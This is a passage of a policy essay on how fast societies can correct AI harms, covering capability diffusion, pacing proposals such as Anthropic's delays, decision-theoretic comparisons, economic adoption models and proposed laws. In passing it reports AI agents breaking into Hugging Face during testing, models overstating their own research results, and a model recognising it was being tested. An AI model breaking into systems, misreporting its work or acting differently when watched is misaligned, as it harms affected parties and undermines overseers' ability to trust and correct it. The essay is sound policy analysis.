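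On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest network, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Reliable success on Zero Energy came less than eight months after the first success on an easier network.

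These results overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. The tests were run with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, found large but less dramatic gains. The success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

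The jump from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy is still a real instance of the sudden change in the ten-step example. Counting the steps a model completes would give a regulator earlier warning.

### How quickly a capability spreads

A new ability first appears in a few expensive models, and most people who might misuse it can't afford to until the price falls. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 when a harm first appears will cost about $950 by the end of a response that takes 11 months.

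Price declines vary widely around the average. In one of Epoch's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell about 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that costs were falling about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only about threefold on another. Price also matters less when only the developer can run a capability, since the developer can refuse or monitor customers.

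That control ends when someone releases a comparable model that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that downloadable models trailed the best ones on cybersecurity by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but warned that they might take longer to match the most recent jumps. The best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

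Society therefore has roughly six months to a year from when the first laboratory develops a capability until almost anyone can use something similar. An 11-month response that begins when a harm appears could use up all of that time. A response that begins when a test first reveals the capability has a better chance of finishing in time, provided someone runs the test and publishes the result.

### Adoption as a brake

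Narayanan and Kapoor think figures like these are little help in predicting how soon AI will change the world. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from useful products, and products from their slow adoption by organisations. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

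Those usage figures are now old, and far more people use AI today. But the underlying point has held up fairly well, because strong test scores still don't guarantee good work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's capability index, but *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer who saw similar results would have good reason to keep people in charge, which would limit the harm a mistake could do.

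Slow adoption delays some harms much more than others. It protects a hospital that tests a diagnostic tool for two years before relying on it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it doesn't delay attackers. It also doesn't delay AI companies' own use of AI. The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased, so Anthropic was using them to help build their successors before any customer could buy them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also running inside a laboratory. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence for premise 5 in hospitals, banks and factories, but poor evidence in cyberattacks and accidents during development.

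### Can AI do AI research?

How much AI progress accelerates from here depends partly on whether AI can do research without people. Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent one devised by people. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its improvement, respectively, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, even with the advantage of already knowing of the method.

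This is consistent with METR's finding, because a model that can't invent a good method may still save its users a great deal of time by writing code and running experiments. But it counts against extrapolating from a twofold speed-up to research that needs no people. However, Epoch tested only one task, and the strongest models it tested were not necessarily the strongest that existed inside the companies.

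### Two forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how much time there will be for repeated correction if the present kind of progress continues. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and greatly slowed development. Previously, even the forecaster in the group who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

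In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. If each correction took two years, that would leave time for about six, one after another, while the AI Futures Project's forecast might not leave time for one.

Even Erdil's view gives governments limited comfort. He put the chance at about 20% that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. By his estimate, a response that starts now and takes two years has nearly a one-in-five chance of arriving too late.

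The shorter forecasts are less independent than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes several people revising their expectations after METR's report. Christiano, for instance, now thinks AI systems could be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months. They may be right, but they are partly reacting to the same heavily redacted evidence about one company, so their agreement supports the shorter forecasts less than it would if each had separate evidence.

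### Shortening the lag

One remedy is to respond faster. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues (2024), defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper proposes adaptation alongside limits on what developers build and release, because those limits block good uses as well as bad ones and become harder to maintain as more developers can build advanced AI.

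They sort adaptations by stage into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For an attack on a water utility, a credible threat of prosecution might deter the attacker, better security might stop the attack, and manual controls might keep the water running if it succeeded. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's email filters, manual controls work whichever model the attacker used.

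Defenders can also use AI. Suppose that attackers' capability doubles every four months and defenders' doubles every six. Over an 11-month lag, attackers' capability grows by a factor of 6.7 and defenders' by about 3.6, so the attackers' advantage grows by a factor of only about 1.9. It would grow by the same amount if defenders didn't improve and attackers' capability doubled once a year. If defenders improved as fast as attackers, the advantage wouldn't grow at all.

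Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei, its chief executive, said that this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Unlike Anthropic, a small hospital doesn't have its own models or a large staff of engineers, and it may run equipment that its maker no longer updates. Slow adoption keeps untested AI out of hospitals, but it also keeps out AI defences, while attackers face no such delay.

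### HAWK

HAWK shows how quickly people can correct a fault when conditions are favourable. It was a method for signing digital documents, designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signatures, and a candidate to become an American standard. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, as PostQuantum.com reported in September.

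Almost everything about this case made correction easy, so what Collingridge calls the control cost was close to zero. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no customers to warn and no equipment to replace. Other experts could check the attack mathematically without waiting for a victim. The designers could withdraw their candidate without a court or a legislature, and they had submitted it for review so that people would look for faults. The discoverers also published the weakness instead of exploiting it.

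The one-day lag also starts only at publication. Expert reviewers had missed the weakness for two years, and a hostile government that found it first would have had no reason to announce it. HAWK is therefore better evidence that AI can find faults early than that faults can be corrected quickly once a product is in use.

Correcting deployed cryptography usually takes far longer. In 2005, researchers announced a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file. In 2017, others produced the first public example of two different files that give the same SHA-1 result. In 2022, the American standards agency told federal users to stop relying on SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after researchers announced the weakness. AI might have found the weakness sooner, but most of the delay came from replacing software and hardware that people depended on.

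### Amodei's case for pacing AI

The other remedy is to slow AI down. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

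Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

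Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

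Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. He still opposes a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be the first to develop more powerful AI.

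Anthropic took voluntary steps at the same time. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

### What the delays would achieve

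The AI Futures Project has one of the few models of AI progress detailed enough to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Its researcher Eli Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay, so the company would lose little of the progress that most affects the model's estimate.

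Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to examine the waiting periods. The table gives their results beside Lifland's.

| Waiting period before a new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
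|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A waiting period has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to each new model. The effect is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. These estimates all depend on one model of how AI speeds up its own development, so their agreement is not independent support.

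Four months is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and less than half the time the EU took to ban nudification tools. But four months could still matter to a government that already had a bill under way.

A single delay and a lasting speed limit also affect overshoot differently. Moving one training run from November to January postpones the next model but leaves the doubling time, T, unchanged, so later harms grow just as fast during the response to them. A lasting limit raises T. If it raised T from four months to six, the overshoot for an 11-month lag would fall from 6.7 to 3.6 in every round.

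The figure of two to three days counts only the lost time, though, not any safety gained by moving staff and securing the company's systems in those six weeks. If that work prevents the theft of a dangerous model, the delay will have been worth far more than three days.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiated one. His group also prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, because a rule that requires waiting for evidence of safety depends on judgements that nobody can yet make reliably.

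A narrower limit on dangerous abilities would be hard to design. AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so a developer may be unable to slow hacking skill much without also slowing useful abilities.

### Rivalry

A company that slows down alone mostly changes which company leads, because everyone else would still face systems that improve at the pace of its fastest rival. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of it by delaying for six weeks.

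In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. It added that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. OpenAI held at the time that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

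Rivals were more receptive by September. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The American and Chinese governments did not support it. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the plan also includes tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which would give China reason to suspect this motive.

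### Verification

Any safety agreement between rivals, including a slowdown, works only if they can check on one another. Outsiders currently can't check even Anthropic's slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. The author still believes the company postponed something, because it had already described a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

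Another gap in the 14-day rule is its exemption for research on safety, alignment and security. The company decides which research falls under the exemption and which is capabilities research, and much of the code could serve both purposes.

In November, OpenAI published figures for how its models' perplexity had changed during pretraining and proposed using such figures as a common yardstick to pace the industry, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is easy to compute, but it wouldn't capture abilities that models gain in later training, when developers now teach them much of what they can do as agents.

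A waiting period may be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific emergency.

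The hash would prove that the developer had a particular model by a particular date. It wouldn't reveal models the developer never registered, or what employees did with a registered model while they waited. An auditor would need records of who ran which model and for what purpose, and embedded evaluators could look for them. But Mowshowitz judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not yet given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, largely to protect their trade secrets.

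## When to wait for harm and when to act before it

Slowing AI down causes some loss even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Waiting causes none in that case, but if the danger is real, somebody has to suffer the first harm before anyone corrects it. A government that can't tell whether the danger is real can still compare the average loss from each choice.

### A worked comparison

Suppose acting now removes the danger completely but causes a loss of 10. If society waits, there is a 20% chance that the danger proves real. The first harm then causes a loss of 20 and the correction another 10, so the average loss from waiting is 0.2 × 30, or 6. This is lower than 10 because there is an 80% chance that the danger isn't real and society loses nothing.

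Now suppose that a real danger has some chance, r, of causing an irrecoverable harm the first time, at a cost of 10,000. The average cost of waiting becomes

0.2 × (30 × (1 − r) + 10,000 × r) = 6 + 1,994r.

This exceeds 10 once r is above about 0.2%. At that point, the overall chance of catastrophe is only one in 2,500 because the danger probably isn't real, but acting now is already the better choice.

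The numbers are invented, and the threshold moves a long way when they change.

| Change to the example | Waiting is worse once r exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| The irrecoverable harm costs 100,000 | 0.02% |
| The irrecoverable harm costs 1,000 | 2.1% |
| Acting now costs 100 | 4.7% |
| The danger has a 5% chance of being real | 1.7% |
| The danger has a 40% chance of being real | 0% (waiting already costs 12) |
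| Acting now only halves the chance that the danger is real | 0.7% |

People don't agree on how large a loss to assign to human extinction, so someone who picks a large enough figure can justify almost any precaution. Nobody can measure r, the risk per round, to a tenth of a percentage point, because even after 20 safe rounds we can't confidently rule out a risk of 14%.

The comparison is more useful for sorting dangers than for settling an argument about a single danger. For an unfair hiring tool, r is practically zero, so waiting for evidence is reasonable as long as someone compensates the people it wrongly rejects. Waiting is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, because few people could confidently put r below 0.2%.

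The example also assumes that correcting the problem later costs no more than correcting it now. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may later have to take more onerous and less effective measures. If the later correction cost 40 instead of 10, waiting would cost 12 on average, and acting now would be cheaper even with no chance of catastrophe.

### The value of keeping a choice open

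The example leaves out the possibility of learning something before the first harm. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that people who expect to learn more should be warier of choices they can't undo. Claude Henry showed the same thing independently that year. A government that leaves a valley alone can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but if it floods the valley now and later finds that the land was worth more dry, it can't get the valley back. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information.

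Suppose a developer is considering releasing a model that anyone can download. Nobody could recall it after release. The release is worth 10 to society if the model is harmless and −30 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20%. Releasing it now is therefore worth 2 on average. If a year of testing would show whether the model is harmful but reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, because the developer would release the model only if it is harmless. If the testing would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30, or 1.2, and the developer should release the model now.

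The same reasoning can favour deployment. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it as soon as harm appears. Suppose withdrawing it limits the damage to 2. Releasing the model now is then worth 7.6, slightly more than waiting for the test results.

Rules can also be hard to undo. A law that creates an agency, or a ban that ends a line of research, may outlast the reason for it. Option value is therefore a reason to make whichever choice is easier to reverse, but people with different views on AI often disagree about which choice that is.

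### Gans on learning through use

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite conclusions about delay. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that society discovers harm only by using AI. In each of two periods, AI brings a benefit b and, if it is harmful, does damage h, which is larger than b. The planner who decides how widely society adopts AI does not know at first whether it is harmful, but starts with a probability p that it is. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

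If people can later stop using AI, the planner should adopt it everywhere at once as long as

p ≤ (1 + d)b / (h + db),

where d is the weight on next period's payoff, as before. Otherwise society shouldn't adopt it at all. (A January 2024 draft of the paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs it describes imply a plus.)

If the benefit b is 1, the harm h is 4 and the discount factor d is 0.9, adopting AI without learning from its use is worthwhile only if p, the probability that it is harmful, is below 25%. Learning through use raises this limit to about 39%. At 30%, for example, adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but there is a 70% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second. That chance is worth 0.63 today, so society accepts the smaller expected loss to learn whether AI is harmful.

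If adoption is irreversible, society must keep suffering any harm it discovers. An optimistic planner then becomes more cautious and may adopt AI in only part of the economy. A mildly pessimistic planner may still adopt some AI to learn.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on irreversible damage

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, however much or little it uses AI. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that there won't be one.

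The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is on its way, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would lower its probability from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

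If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth can justify slower adoption because a faster-growing technology also does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little when the benefits keep growing for so long. The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this result to cases where the damage is large.

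Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that governments can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% figure, for instance, is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser disasters.

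### Which assumption drives the difference

Gans also adds Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning to his own model. He calls it "lab learning" because tests can reveal harm without anyone adopting AI. The table shows the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period, using the values above and assuming that a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a real harm in that period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
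|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | About 69% | None |
| 27% | All | About 45% | None |
| 35% | All | None | None |

Irreversibility calls for caution, but how much depends on how society learns about harm. Delaying adoption teaches people nothing if harm can be discovered only through use, but if laboratory tests can reveal it, the public need not be exposed first. Acemoglu and Lensman write that they assumed learning was independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and that in practice early adoption might help people learn or increase the risk.

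Recent cases fit neither assumption well. The experiment on covert persuasion needed real users, but it detected the effect through random assignment. In Gans's model, by contrast, detection depends on how many people use AI. His policy advice is closer to the experiment than his model is. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small-scale experiments that identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

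Learning through use can also be far slower than Gans assumes. In his model, if everyone adopts a harmful technology, they always discover the harm by the next period. Drivers almost everywhere used leaded petrol for decades before anyone measured its effects on children.

Learning from laboratory tests also carries risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had adopted the model behind most of the attack. Neither paper accounts for harm from AI that nobody has yet adopted.

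Neither model includes a harm that ends society's ability to choose. Gans focuses mainly on harms like misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and irreversible adoption in his model means only that a finite harm continues. So his case for learning through use is reasonable for a tutoring program but is of little use for judging a system that might seize power. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay doesn't depend on extinction, which makes it harder to dismiss as science fiction.

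Gans also suggests preparing for harm before it appears, for example by spending on cybersecurity. He recommends funding research on several kinds of AI, so that a regulator who discovers a fault in one can switch people to a safer one. Having alternatives would also reduce the lock-in that Collingridge worried about.

### Thierer's default

Many policy arguments are about who must prove their case while the evidence is unclear. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that governments should permit innovation unless someone shows that it is harmful. He opposes the precautionary principle, which in its strict forms requires developers to prove a product is safe before selling it. He thinks the principle stops people from learning by trial and error, and that society never sees the products it loses as a result.

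Thierer prefers remedies that apply after harm, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He objects that preventive rules can miss unforeseen harms and restrict products that would have been safe. They also tend to stay in force unchanged. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated.

Thierer makes an exception for extreme cases, in which the possible harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons qualify, and that some police uses of profiling software may too. If the "or" means that being catastrophic is enough by itself, the exception covers most of what people fear from advanced AI. But Thierer also wants critics to prove the risk by weighing its costs and benefits, and nobody can prove a one-in-2,500 chance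 of something that has never happened.

Dean Ball makes a political case for reacting. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that in a democracy the public is supposed to have an impulse first, and the government is supposed to respond. That is a good reason for officials not to act long before voters want them to, but a weaker reason to wait for harm, because voters can worry about something that hasn't happened yet.

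In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) also opposes rules against speculative harms, but on the condition that governments invest in the technical ability to watch what AI does, detect new harms and step in quickly. Without that investment, permitting innovation by default means hoping that somebody notices the harms.

### How much evidence to demand

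The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early and waiting for proof can both fail. The dilemma gets worse when AI improves quickly, because good evidence about one generation of models may arrive only after developers have replaced it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that asking for more evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure also get less attention than those that are easy to measure. A good record can mislead people too. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, its nine successful missions had contributed to engineers' neglect of safety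 warnings.

They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. To make the point about AI, they print three statements that demand better evidence and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress opposing an AI bill in 2024. The comparison is a good reminder that calls for more evidence are easy to abuse, but it doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong about the bill.

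Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

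They list 15 such measures, including registering large models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

The worked example supports them. Suppose a process rule costs 1 and has a 50% chance of revealing a real danger before it does any harm, after which the government pays 10 to correct it. The average cost is

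1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (30 + 9,970r)) = 5 + 997r.

This is lower than the loss from waiting, whatever r is, and lower than the loss from acting now until r reaches about 0.5%. Above that, acting now is better than relying on even a good early warning, because half of the real dangers still get through.

The result holds only if the rule costs little. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since at worst some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. That is probably true for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Independent risk assessments cost much more, and the rules would help only if officials have the staff to read the reports and the power to act on them.

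### Grace and the cost of getting it wrong

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people in AI policy worry far too much about excessive regulation. She thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little, and that badly designed rules will mostly just slow AI down. She also sees little risk of an extremely long halt. She compares people who fear one to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

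Grace's first claim depends partly on the second. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve, so a halt that never ended might count as one. If acting now in the worked example carries a 0.1% chance of a permanent loss as bad as the catastrophe, the average loss from acting rises from 10 to 20, and waiting is better until r reaches about 0.7%. Grace is right that the stakes are unequal if a halt is easy to end, but this is much less obvious if a halt is hard to end.

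In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that nobody is close to a reliable way of controlling powerful AI. He therefore expects AI rules to last, since regulators would have reason to stay worried for a long time. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has been falling about tenfold a year, so more and more organisations could build a system of any given power. To keep control, regulators would have to extend the rules to more and more people, then to ordinary chips and software, and eventually to most countries.

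This is a serious objection to permanent limits on a fixed level of capability. It is weaker against a short pause, which could end before prices had fallen very far. Hanson also thinks regulation has worked best when it dealt with concrete examples of things going wrong. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 did that, but with an irrecoverable harm, the example would come too late.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

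The most drastic American proposal is a bill from two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders' office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

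The ban is fully preventive, since it would apply before the first harm and would not depend on anyone recognising a warning shot. It would, however, depend on someone recognising superintelligence. The bill's definition covers AI able to carry out the disempowerment of humanity, as well as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Prosecutors might argue that the best current models already qualify, and the companies could cite Epoch AI's finding that none of these models met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff.

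The pause is easier to reverse than the ban, but its length would depend on how quickly the government could set up a cabinet-level agency, and the sponsors' summary gives no deadline. Requiring Congress to vote again after a fixed date would answer part of Hanson's objection and keep more options open.

A similar bill in Britain, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, is unlikely to pass because private members' bills rarely become law there, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

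### If-then commitments

Governments and companies can take a middle course between a ban and waiting for harm by agreeing in advance what they will do if a particular finding appears. Holden Karnofsky described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model becomes able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help from it. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen can still agree on what to do if it does. If the finding never appears, the commitment requires little beyond the testing.

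Timing is the main difficulty. If a defence takes 11 months to build and the dangerous capability doubles every four months, the trigger has to go off when the capability is at about 15% of the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every two months, that falls to about 2%, and the trigger would produce many false alarms. A company can avoid this problem by building the defence beforehand, but then it is paying for prevention.

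A trigger can also depend on the wrong event. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the cyberattacks of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. A rule that took effect only when a company released a model would have come too late for all of them. Triggers therefore also need to apply during training and before internal use.

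A test result may be unclear. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule to stop if tests find a danger would not have blocked the release, but a rule to stop unless tests show that the model is safe would have. Frances Kelsey used the stricter standard in 1960 when she returned the thalidomide application as incomplete.

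Voluntary commitments are also weak because the company that makes them can change them. In 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. This is understandable for a company that fears losing customers, but it means the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone. A law that bound all developers would remove that excuse if the penalties were large enough to deter violations.

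### Powers that exist before anyone needs them

A government can also give an agency the power to inspect, recall or halt AI systems and let it decide when to do so. This suits dangers that nobody can describe well enough to write a trigger for. The FDA nearly lacked the authority to recover Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, whereas California could restrict Waymo within days because it had already written the necessary rules.

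The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes one such proposal. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. The sponsors wrote the bill in response to one incident, but the emergency power would apply to later ones.

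Without powers designed for AI, officials tend to improvise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

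The episode shows that the American government can act quickly and before a disaster when it wants to. But Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. Nobody outside the negotiations could easily tell what evidence justified the restrictions or what had changed when the government lifted them, so other developers could learn little from the case.

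An agency may also fail to use a power the law gives it. If it must first prove that catastrophe is imminent, it will probably act late, because it is least likely to have that kind of proof. California's restriction on Waymo suggests a better design, because officials needed only modest evidence to impose it and can fairly easily correct it if they restrict too much or too little.

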